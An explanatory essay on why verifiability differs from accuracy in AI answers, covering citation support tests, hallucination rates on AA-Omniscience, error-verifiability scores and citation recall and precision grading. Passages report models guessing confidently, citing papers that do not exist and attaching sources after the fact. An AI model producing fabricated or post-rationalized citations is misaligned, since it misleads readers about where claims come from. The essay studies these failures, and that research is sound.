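# Verifiability as a separate goal from accuracy in AI answers

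## What it means for an AI answer to be verifiable

Verifiability is how well and how easily a reader can establish whether an answer is right. Accuracy is the share of answers that are true, whether or not anyone can tell. Developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and AI search, usually report accuracy, which they measure by asking the model questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Someone who asks the model a new question has no answer key and has to decide from what is on the screen whether to believe the answer.

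### Four kinds of answer

A single question can show that accuracy and verifiability are separate properties. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models recall facts, gives the example of asking how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off, in millions of British thermal units. The right answer is 24.8. Suppose an assistant replies in one of four ways.

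| | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| True | "24.8", with a link to the coal coke row of an official energy table | "24.8", with no source |
| False | "28.0", with a link to the same row, where the figure is 24.8 | "28.0", with no source |

A reader who does not know the fuel trade will find 24.8 and 28.0 equally plausible if neither has a link. Adding a link doesn't make 28.0 any less wrong, but a reader who clicks it will reject the figure within a minute.

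Verifiability comes in degrees, depending largely on how much effort it takes to check a claim. "Uncheckable" here is shorthand for hard to check, since a persistent reader could find a table of fuel values without the assistant's help. Some claims, such as a figure that appears only in a company's private files, would take more effort to check than any ordinary reader would make.

### How a system comes to cite a source

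A language model working alone writes from what it absorbed in training and has no source page to cite. A citing system adds a search. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) describes such systems as a cross between a traditional search engine and a chatbot like ChatGPT. The software turns the user's question into search queries, collects the resulting pages and picks out passages that look relevant. It then gives the question and passages to the model, which writes an answer with numbered markers linking its sentences to pages. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A deep research agent repeats this cycle many times, planning its own searches, and then writes a long report with many citations. The procedure does not guarantee that a cited page supports the sentence it is attached to.

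To verify an answer, a checker first splits it into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that is true or false by itself, and one sentence often contains several. For example, "cups can be glass or plastic" contains two. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) requires a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. It exempts only things like a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

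The checker then asks whether the source supports the claim, meaning that someone who read the source would find the claim in it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced the usual test, which they named "Attributable to Identified Sources", in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the checker puts "According to cited webpages" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree with the whole sentence. Researchers calculate two scores from these verdicts, citation recall (the share of claims that their sources fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their claim). The test doesn't check whether the claim is true, so a false claim passes if the cited page contains the same mistake.

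Many answers have no web page to check them against. The solution to an algebra problem comes with working, and advice comes with reasons. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this material the justification: the reasoning or explanation that the reader sees alongside the answer, excluding any hidden reasoning inside the model. They define error verifiability as how well the justification lets a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones. To measure it, they show a rater a question, an answer and a justification, and ask whether the answer is right. The rater can be a person or an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Researchers use AI judges because they cannot collect human verdicts on the scale they need.

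### What has to hold before a citation helps

A citation can help a reader only if the source exists. Language models sometimes cite papers that nobody wrote, and *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points to cases that reached the published record of elite venues.

A cited source must support the claim as well as be on the same topic. Readers easily confuse the two, and retrieval software makes the confusion worse. It commonly converts texts into lists of numbers and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's, which finds pages on the same subject whatever their conclusions. In an example from Rasheed and colleagues, a search for the claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y returns papers that mention both, including some that refute the claim. They also describe ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, which planned correct syntheses but attributed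 the reaction conditions to papers whose experiments used different catalysts or starting materials.

Liu and colleagues open with a similar case. When asked about discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope, a search system answered that Webb had captured the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, and linked to NASA. The NASA page is real and is about Webb and such planets, but it reports that researchers had used Webb to confirm a planet's existence for the first time, not that Webb had taken the first direct image of one. Someone who asked because they knew little about the telescope would probably not notice the difference.

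The source also has to be reliable, since a page can fully support a claim that is false. And the reader has to be able to find the relevant passage in reasonable time. A link to a 300-page report may meet every other condition and still take hours to check. Rasheed and colleagues argue that most of the effort in checking deep research reports goes into tracing which passage is supposed to support which sentence. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of fact-checking for such reports, found that even specialists in the field were unreliable when they labelled the claims.

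Losses compound across the five conditions. If each condition held for 90% of the citations that had met the earlier ones, only about 59% of citations would meet all five. A tool that tests whether links open checks only the first condition.

### Whether the model used the source

A citation can meet all five conditions and still mislead readers about where the claim came from. The model may have written the sentence from what it learned in training and then attached a page that happened to fit, which researchers call post-rationalization. They use the term citation faithfulness for cases where the model did use the cited source to produce the claim. Nelson Liu told Stanford HAI that it was unclear how often the systems relied on the pages they retrieved and how often they departed from them and generated their own material.

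Whether a model used the source it cites hardly matters to a reader who checks one claim, because a reliable passage that supports the claim is enough. But it matters a good deal to someone who checks ten claims out of a hundred and wants to infer something about the other ninety, or to a company that updates its manual and needs the assistant's answers to change with it. Faithfulness and support can also fail separately. If a model draws on a page and misreads it, the citation is faithful but doesn't support the claim.

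### Why accuracy is not enough by itself

An accuracy score is an average over many answers, and a reader usually has one answer in hand. AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs, gives an idea of how much the average hides. In its original form it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models had no search tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident, since no answer was better than a wrong one. Jackson and colleagues sort the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), and compute two figures:

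accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second figure measures how often the model guesses when it can't answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined or gave a partial answer to the rest, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

That 59% belongs to OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. So guessing is not inherent to the technology, but it does not disappear as models learn more either. In the November 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Grok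 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Leading models now score far higher on a harder set of questions, but several still guess at least half the time when they do not know the answer.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, before Claude Fable 5.2 joined it, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, roughly one in four of the answers it gave was wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right, 58%, but only about one in fourteen of its answers was wrong, so a reader had less reason to doubt them. The models had no search engine, and only an expert would be likely to know the answers, so these error rates will not carry over to everyday use. But in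 everyday use too, a short wrong answer, such as a date or a name, looks just like a short right one.

Average accuracy can also make readers seem better at checking answers than they are. In a simple example from Zhu and colleagues, a model is right on 90% of questions, so someone who accepts every answer without reading the justification is also right 90% of the time, despite catching no errors.

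A second argument for verifiability would hold even if average accuracy were very high. Doctors and lawyers have to answer for the doses they set and the briefs they file, and telling a patient that the system is right nine times in ten doesn't explain why she received this dose. The doctor needs something to inspect, such as the relevant paragraph of a guideline or line of a calculation, which a colleague can also check for mistakes. Rasheed and colleagues argue in a position paper that builders of research agents should treat the auditing of individual claims as a separate design goal. They propose measuring how many claims link to evidence, whether those links are sound, whether the report shows conflicts in the evidence, and how much effort an audit takes. The last measure seems to me worth singling out because accuracy scores don't account for the reader's time.

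### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it puts at 80% are true. Declining to answer when unsure, which AA-Omniscience rewards, is a crude form of the same skill. Calibration can help a reader decide which claims to check first. But "24.8, and I am 80% sure" gives the reader no evidence to check. About one in five such claims will be false, and the reader can't tell which from the confidence figure. The reader also can't check the 80% itself unless somebody has kept a record of how earlier claims turned out.

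A system that sounds certain of everything can be badly calibrated and still easy to check, if it links every claim to the table row that supports it. When Zhu and colleagues had justifications reworded so that their tone matched the model's actual confidence, raters did not get better at catching errors.

### Wikipedia's rule and its critics

Liu and colleagues took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, whose readers had long faced a similar problem, because they could not judge the competence of the strangers who wrote its fluent text. In May 2005, for example, an unregistered editor posted a hoax biography that described the journalist John Seigenthaler as a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and it stayed up until September.

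Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires editors to find a reliable published source for anything they add, even if they are sure it is true. The burden of proof lies with whoever adds the material. The material must appear explicitly in the source, and the citation should ideally give a page number. Other editors may remove a passage that lacks a required citation.

For years Wikipedia's policy expressed this as "verifiability, not truth", a phrase that now appears only in a footnote. Outsiders took it for indifference to facts. History News Network's *Wikipedia's epistemological methods* (2008) suggests it could be read as a postmodern view of truth or as a practical concession to the kind of community Wikipedia is. The older wording, which The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth* quotes at length, supports the practical reading because it contrasts what readers can check with what editors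 merely think is true.

*Verifiable but not false*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, distinguishes being true to the sources from being true to the facts. If five newspapers print the same early account of an event and later reports correct it, an article that cites all five is faithful to its sources but wrong. An AI answer based on those five newspapers would also be wrong, even though its cit ations would score perfectly.

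Wikipedia's policy on sources is a poor guide for AI answers in one respect. It tells editors not to reject a source because it is expensive or hard to reach, so an article can cite a book in a distant archive. That works when one editor can check the book on behalf of everyone who reads the article. An AI answer often has a single reader and nobody has checked it before, so it goes unchecked if that reader can't get the source or doesn't have time to check it.

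### The objection that checking will become pointless

If systems become accurate enough, people may have little reason to check their answers, just as they do not redo a calculator's sums. Liu himself told Stanford HAI that he almost never checks the sources when he reads Wikipedia, saying, "I just trust it." A designer who spends money on citations that nobody opens could perhaps have spent it on improving the answers.

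Part of the reply is that Liu's trust depends on other people, who do open the sources and remove what fails the check. In the same interview he called a source for every statement the bare minimum he would need before he began to trust generated answers. Somebody also has to check a great many answers before anyone can know that a system is accurate enough to use without checking. Some checking is therefore necessary, but a particular reader may not need to spend ten minutes on a particular answer, and the objection may well be right for a trivial question to a very accurate system. That depends on how often the system is wrong, how much harm an unnoticed error would do and how long the check takes, which a later section will examine.

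## Testing whether more accurate models give more verifiable answers

A buyer could compare models on accuracy alone if the most accurate model always gave the most checkable answers. Zhu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with their measure of error verifiability, and concluded that gains in accuracy leave verifiability unchanged or reduce it. Their tables support the narrower conclusion that as models become more accurate, raters tend to recognise right answers more easily but have more trouble catching wrong ones.

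### How the score works

A rater first sees a question and the model's answer, without the justification, and decides whether the answer is right. The rater then sees the justification and decides again. Zhu and colleagues sort the responses into four groups, based on whether the answer is right and whether the rater's first verdict was correct. They calculate how often the second verdict is correct in each group, and their score, v_bal (for "balanced verifiability"), is the mean of those four rates.

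| The answer is | Without the justification, the rater | With the justification, share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | accepted it | 0.60 |
| Wrong | rejected it | 0.85 |
| Right | rejected it | 0.75 |
| Right | accepted it | 0.95 |

v_bal = (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.79

In the first row, raters misjudged the bare answer, and reading the justification corrected their mistake in 60% of cases. In the last row, reading the justification led raters to abandon a right answer in 5% of cases.

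If a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts every answer after seeing the justification, the four cells score 0, 0, 1 and 1. v_bal is then 0.5, because wrong answers count as much as right ones, however rare they are. A rater who ignores the justification and repeats the first verdict also gets 0.5, scoring 0 in the two cells where that verdict was mistaken and 1 in the other two. To score above 0.5, a rater has to correct mistaken verdicts at a higher rate than they abandon correct ones.

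### The models, questions and raters

Zhu and colleagues scored seven models, none of which is a leading model today. Three are small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama3.1-8B, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B). Zhu and colleagues call the other four frontier models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama4-Maverick, Grok-4 and Qwen3), although the Qwen3 they used also has only 8 billion parameters.

The questions were a random sample of 200 from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, and MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge. TruthfulQA contains questions that models tend to answer confidently and wrongly.

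The raters were three cheap commercial models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They could write up to 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before giving a verdict when they saw only the answer, but had to say yes or no immediately when they saw the justification.

### What happened during post-training

Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, and preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to train it towards the preferred one. Zhu and colleagues scored Tulu and OLMo at four points in this process. The results for Tulu on GSM8K are below. The last four columns give the share of correct verdicts in each cell.

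| Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Right, first rejected | Right, first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 32% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Preference tuning | 82% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Released model | 88% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

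Post-training as a whole improved v_bal. For both models and on all four benchmarks, the released version scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the raw model. Zhu and colleagues say that v_bal changed little, while accuracy rose by 56 points, the largest gain in the study. Their description of v_bal is fair for the training after supervised fine-tuning, where the change ranged from a drop of 0.018 to a rise of 0.046.

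The average combines gains for right answers with losses for wrong ones. From the raw model to the released one, the two cells for right answers each rose by about 0.26, while the cells for wrong answers fell by 0.05 and 0.07. The sharpest drop came with preference tuning. Raters who had accepted a wrong answer changed their minds after reading the justification 72% of the time before this stage and 60% after it. The final stage of training recovered about half of that loss.

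This drop was unusually large, but drops were common. In six of the eight cases, preference tuning lowered the score for wrong answers that raters had first accepted, and in all eight it lowered the score for those they had first rejected. Zhu and colleagues suggest that tuning makes every justification more fluent, including the bad ones, and so removes cues that something is wrong. However, they did not measure fluency, and a model gets a different set of questions wrong at 82% accuracy than at 66%.

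### Comparing models with each other

| Benchmark | Highest v_bal (accuracy) | Lowest v_bal (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B, 0.804 (78%) | DeepSeek-V3, 0.569 (96%) |
| MATH500 | Llama4-Maverick, 0.833 (90%) | Qwen3, 0.516 (98%) |
| MMLU | OLMo2-7B, 0.654 (56%) | Grok-4, 0.539 (72%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Tulu3.1-8B, 0.700 (38%) | Grok-4, 0.615 (69%) |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3, 0.673 (66%) | Grok-4, 0.553 (78%) |

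On every benchmark, one of the more accurate models scored lowest. On GSM8K, raters who had first accepted a wrong answer from Llama3.1-8B changed their minds 60% of the time after reading its working, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

Zhu and colleagues' claim that this trend holds consistently across all five benchmarks is too strong, because an accurate model's errors are not always hard to spot. On MATH500, Llama4-Maverick answered 90% of the questions correctly and had the best v_bal by a clear margin, ahead of models that answered fewer than half correctly.

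They also tried to raise a single model's accuracy by having it write five responses and keeping the one it rated most likely to be correct. On MATH500, this raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy by 4 points and lowered its v_bal by 0.05. Tulu's accuracy rose by almost 9 points, and its v_bal hardly changed.

### Whether harder questions explain the result

Stronger models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on hard ones. A rater might miss those errors no matter who wrote the justification. In that case v_bal would fall as accuracy rose, even if the justifications stayed just as clear. Sorting responses by the rater's first verdict removes some of this effect but probably not all, because a yes or no is a crude measure of how hard an answer is to judge.

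The cells for wrong answers also become very small. Qwen3's errors on MATH500 make up 2% of its responses, equivalent to four questions out of 200, yet they determine half of its score. Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of responses in each cell or margins of error. With so few errors, one or two mistakes in the answer key could lower a model's score considerably. The lowest scores on the two mathematics benchmarks are therefore the least certain.

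*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the difficulty of a problem from the strength of the model that solved it. In the study, 15 models, including open ones with up to 72 billion parameters, solved 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning and checked each other's solutions. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and a problem counted as hard if few of the attempts succeeded. The checkers were better at recognising right solutions on easier problems. Their ability to reject wrong solutions had no consistent relationship with difficulty, but it fell substantially as the model that had written the solution became stronger.

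That is fairly good evidence that harder questions are not the whole explanation. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 shrank by 76%. A company that already pays for a checker may therefore gain less than it expects from a stronger model, because more of that model's errors will get past the check.

### Reasoning that a weaker model can follow

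Another way to deal with difficulty is to compare models on the same questions. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* with 12 open models that write long reasoning traces before answering. They kept the questions that all the large models had answered correctly. They then gave a much weaker model progressively longer openings of each trace, up to the whole, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Its average accuracy across these lengths shows how useful the reasoning is to a less capable reader.

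The more accurate reasoning models tended to rank lower for this usefulness. The correlation was −0.39, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed, and controlling for trace length barely changed it. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh out of 12 for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were prominent exceptions to the tendency. They tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and ranked first and third for usefulness. Zhu and colleagues found a similar tendency, also with prominent exceptions.

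Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces help a weaker model catch mistakes, since a trace that helps it finish a problem may not do this. To test every model's reasoning with comparable errors, they had a larger model plant a wrong answer partway through a sound trace and carry it through to the conclusion, changing as little else as possible. On competition mathematics, the models whose traces had been most useful also produced traces that a weak checker judged more reliably. The rank correlation between usefulness and the share of the checker's error reports that were correct was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for errors the models had made themselves.

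The checker's performance varied widely between models. Roytburg and colleagues scored it on a scale that penalises both false alarms and missed errors, where 1 is perfect. On Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces, it scored 0.93 for planted errors and 0.80 for natural ones. On GPT-OSS-120B's traces, it scored 0.83 for planted errors and 0.47 for natural ones. On graduate-level science questions, the link between usefulness and checking disappeared once they controlled for length. They attribute this to the weak checker's lack of knowledge, since it can redo a step of algebra but cannot tell from the trace whether a claim about chemistry is true.

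Zhu and colleagues also cite Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) in support of their result. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* gave the reasoning of four models to ten smaller ones and counted how often a smaller model reached the same final answer as the model that produced the reasoning. On GSM8K, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than Phi4-Reasoning (94% to 81%), but the smaller models reproduced its answers less often (80% of the time against 88%). Across five benchmarks, the rankings by accuracy and by how often answers were reproduced had a mean correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.20.

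That number is weak evidence because four models form only six pairs. A τ of 0.33, the highest value on any benchmark, means that the two rankings agreed on four pairs and disagreed on two. Aggarwal and colleagues also use "verifiability" to mean something different from error verifiability. Their score rises if a model's reasoning leads a reader to the same wrong answer, whereas v_bal falls when a rater accepts that answer.

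In later experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues gave seven receiving models GSM8K reasoning written by author models. The receivers reached the author model's answer 97% of the time, and the reasoning corrected 73% of the errors they had made alone. When the author models wrote deliberately corrupted reasoning, it overturned 49% of the answers that the receivers had got right by themselves. Reasoning that is easy to follow can therefore also lead readers to mistakes, and the researchers warn builders not to treat reliable transfer as a sign of quality.

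### Whether people judge as the AI raters do

Zhu and colleagues compared their AI raters with 19 university students. Each student judged eight MATH500 answers with the justification and eight others without it, with up to four minutes per question and no paper or calculator. Their verdicts were correct 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. With about 145 judgements in each condition, the gap is about four judgements, too few to show that justifications did harm. All the students had passed a test of spotting errors in such solutions, and they could evidently judge most of the answers unaided. The study therefore provides little evidence about readers who can't solve the problems themselves, who presumably need a justification most.

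The AI raters started out less accurate. When they had to reply at once, the justification raised their accuracy on the same items from 55.0% to 84.8%. When they could reason first, they reached 85.0% from the bare answer, so the justification helped them about as much as a short piece of their own reasoning. In the settings that Zhu and colleagues adopted for all their other experiments, agreement between the AI raters and the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A v_bal score is therefore only a rough guide to what people would do.

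The scores also depend on how the raters work. When the AI raters were also given room to think about the justification, they got 90.8% of these items right. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found something similar for AI judges that handle images as well as text. Telling them to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers with persuasive explanations by 25%, and having them answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. The effect on individual judges ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points to a loss of 1 point. More careful raters would probably have caught more of the errors that Zhu and colleagues' raters missed. That would raise the scores in general, but it wouldn't necessarily close the gaps between models, since the same raters judged all of them.

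### Explanations that allow checking

The weak effect of justifications on the students fits an older argument. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people who make decisions with AI advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice. Explanations rarely help because most of them describe how the AI reached its conclusion instead.

In the main example, an AI system answers that a maze has a way through and draws the path. Finding a path could take a person several minutes, but checking whether the drawn one crosses a wall takes seconds. If it does cross a wall, the maze may still have another way through. In a contrasting example, an AI system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, which a person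 checking the answer would have to read the whole review to discover.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let the person verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI system's answer and confidence score produced the benefit even without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but the evidence is weaker because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Mazes and trivia questions also differ from predictions about bail or loans in many ways besides verifiability.

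They also show that a very inaccurate system can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose an AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let a person tell whether an answer is right. Someone who gets 80% of such tasks right alone can accept the system's correct answers and solve the remaining tasks without it. Their expected accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%.

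More recent evidence from AI checkers supports the same conclusion. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) gave an AI verifier a candidate answer and the evidence for it, with or without a sound explanation. Leaving out the explanation changed the results by at most three percentage points, so a sound explanation may add little once a checker has the evidence. Explanations with factual errors had a larger effect and can still mislead the checker.

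### What raised the score and what did not

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the three small models' justifications without changing any final answers. If Fok and Weld are right, rewording a justification should help readers verify the answer only a little, and adding new evidence should help more.

Rewording the responses did little to raise v_bal. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, a formal style, and a shorter, simpler version. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered v_bal for all three models, by up to 0.080. On MATH500 and the factual questions, the effects were small and went both ways. The hedging described earlier, in which they rewrote the least confident responses to sound unsure, did no better. In most settings, hedging all of the responses or none worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02. If confidence had separated wrong answers from right ones, hedging only some responses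 would have worked best.

For mathematics, a method called reflect-and-rephrase worked better. A model compares the response with several alternative responses to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification so that the doubtful steps stand out. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on the two mathematics benchmarks. Most of the gain usually came from raters doubting more of the wrong answers, though for Llama3.1-8B on MATH500 they also doubted more of the right ones. On factual questions the method was unreliable, and it lowered Tulu's score on TruthfulQA by 0.069. Comparing responses tends to expose slips in arithmetic, but several responses can easily repeat the same false belief.

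For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used an outside fact-checker. Their method, oracle-rephrase, splits the justification into claims and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark each one as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. It then rewrites the justification with a visible note beside each doubtful claim. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an imperfect oracle because it also makes mistakes. It was also far more capable than the models it checked, an advantage that the developer of a leading model would not have.

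The size of these gains is uncertain. The study reports Tulu's unmodified score on GSM8K as 0.757, 0.788 or 0.839 in different tables, a spread as wide as the largest improvement from comparing alternatives. Still, comparing alternatives raised the score in all six mathematics comparisons, and the fact-checker raised it in all six factual ones, which would be unlikely if neither had any effect.

Both methods work on a finished response, whereas prover-verifier games train a model to write checkable solutions. Because the final answer had to stay the same, a justification could point out an error and still end with the wrong answer. A company with such a fact-checker would presumably use it to correct the answer. The remaining errors would be the ones the fact-checker had missed, with no note beside them, and readers might find those harder to catch than the errors they see now.

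## Scoring whether cited sources support the claims

Zhu and colleagues measured whether a rater could tell right answers from wrong ones. For answers that cite sources, researchers usually measure something narrower: whether the sources contain what the answer says. Besides splitting the answer into claims and judging support, a grader has to decide which claims need a citation, match citations to claims and fetch the cited pages. Three scores follow from the verdicts:

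citation recall = claims that their sources fully support / claims that need support

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and it stays close to the lower of the two. With 10% recall and 90% precision, F1 is 18%, while an ordinary average would be 50%. Graders need both scores because each is easy to raise alone. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would probably have high recall, but few of its citations would be relevant. An answer whose only citation supports its sentence has 100% precision, even if every other sentence is uncited.

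### A worked example

Suppose an answer consists of four sentences, all of them true.

| Sentence | Pages it cites | What the grader finds |
|---|---|---|
| First | Page 1 | Page 1 supports the sentence |
| Second | Pages 2 and 3 | Page 2 supports the sentence, page 3 does not |
| Third | Page 4 | Page 4 is on the topic but does not support the sentence |
| Fourth | None | Nothing to check |

Accuracy is 100%. Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is also 50%, and so is F1.

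Deleting the last two sentences raises recall to 100%, because both remaining sentences have full support. Two of the three remaining citations are good, so precision is 67% and F1 is 80%. The answer is no more accurate, and the reader has lost two true statements. None of the three formulas accounts for that loss, so a system can improve its citation scores by writing less. It can also improve them by declining difficult questions, which is why Liu and colleagues reported how often each system gave no answer.

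### How the grading rules change the score

Graders must first decide how much text to score as one claim. Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim, which is simple but harsh on long sentences. If a sentence states three facts and its source supports only two, the whole sentence counts as unsupported. Scoring each fact separately would give two supported claims out of three, but a fragment may make no sense alone. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia". A judge who sees only that sentence cannot know what "it" is, so they show the judge the whole answer.

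Graders also disagree about which statements need a source. Liu and colleagues require one for almost every statement. Xu and colleagues exempt sentences that repeat the user's question, reason from earlier sentences, or draw on the model's own knowledge instead of the retrieved pages. These exemptions covered 13% of the statements in their human-annotated answers. The exemption for the model's own knowledge is hard to justify for readers. In one of their examples, an answer gives the molecular formula of phenol when the retrieved pages mention only its molar mass. The model had no retrieved page to cite for the formula, but that leaves a reader who doubts it with no source to check.

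Then the grader has to match citations to claims. Liu and colleagues count only citations within the sentence itself. Writers often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, and under this rule every sentence before the last would count as uncited. Suppose the uncited sentence in the example came just before the first sentence, and page 1 supported both. A grader who also applied citations to earlier sentences would put recall at 75% instead of 50%.

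How much of the source the judge reads can matter more than any of this. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators whole web pages, but automatic graders often work with extracts. Giving the judge only the opening of a long document saves money, but Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that it makes several times as many citations appear unsupported, because the judge never reaches the supporting passage. They move a window through the full text instead. For cases where the grader has no extract, *CiteGuard* (2025) adds a search step so that the judge can look for the relevant text.

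The last choice is how to score partial support. Liu and colleagues grade each citation's support as full, partial or none. A partly supporting citation counts towards precision only if the sentence's sources support all of it together and none does so alone. In their example, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Both citations count because the sentence needs both pages for full support. The organisers of a 2024 evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests for search technology, gave half a point for partial support. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) accepts a citation that supports at least one fact in the relevant part of the answer. If a sentence contains three facts and its only source supports one of them, the citation earns 0 under Liu and colleagues' rule, 0.5 under the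 TREC rule and 1 under the *MultAttnAttrib* rule.

Applied to the four-sentence example, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The fourth sentence needs no citation | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| Page 4 earns half a point as partial support | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| The judge reads only the first citation in each sentence | 50% | 67% | 57% |
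| Any sentence with a citation counts towards recall | 75% | 50% | 60% |

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to evaluating language-model applications, provides a real example of the last row. It defines citation recall as the number of claims with citations divided by the total number of claims, so a system could score 100% with irrelevant links. A buyer comparing two vendors' figures for "citation recall" first needs to see how each vendor defines it.

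### From one document to four search engines

Rashkin and colleagues developed their support test in work on systems that had to stay faithful to a given source. They tried it on answers in conversation, summaries of documents and descriptions of tables. In all three tasks the output was supposed to follow from the source, so there was no need to check whether the system had cited enough pages or the right ones. A search engine that writes answers chooses its own sources and decides where to cite them, and Liu and colleagues introduced citation recall and precision to measure how well it does that.

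In February and March 2023, four systems each received 1,450 questions. These included old Google queries, posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and essay topics from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. The 34 annotators first rated each answer's usefulness without seeing its citations, then judged whether the citations supported its claims.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
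|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | 4.62 |

Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. The recall figure, which later papers often quote, is low largely because YouChat rarely cited anything. The other three systems averaged 65% recall. Their F1 scores were almost equal, but Bing Chat had higher precision and the other two had higher recall.

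Liu and colleagues also reported that systems whose answers seemed more useful had worse citations. The correlation with usefulness was −0.96 for precision and −0.53 for recall, but both figures are based on only the four system averages in the table. The recall correlation is negative only because of YouChat. Among the other three systems, those that seemed more useful had higher recall.

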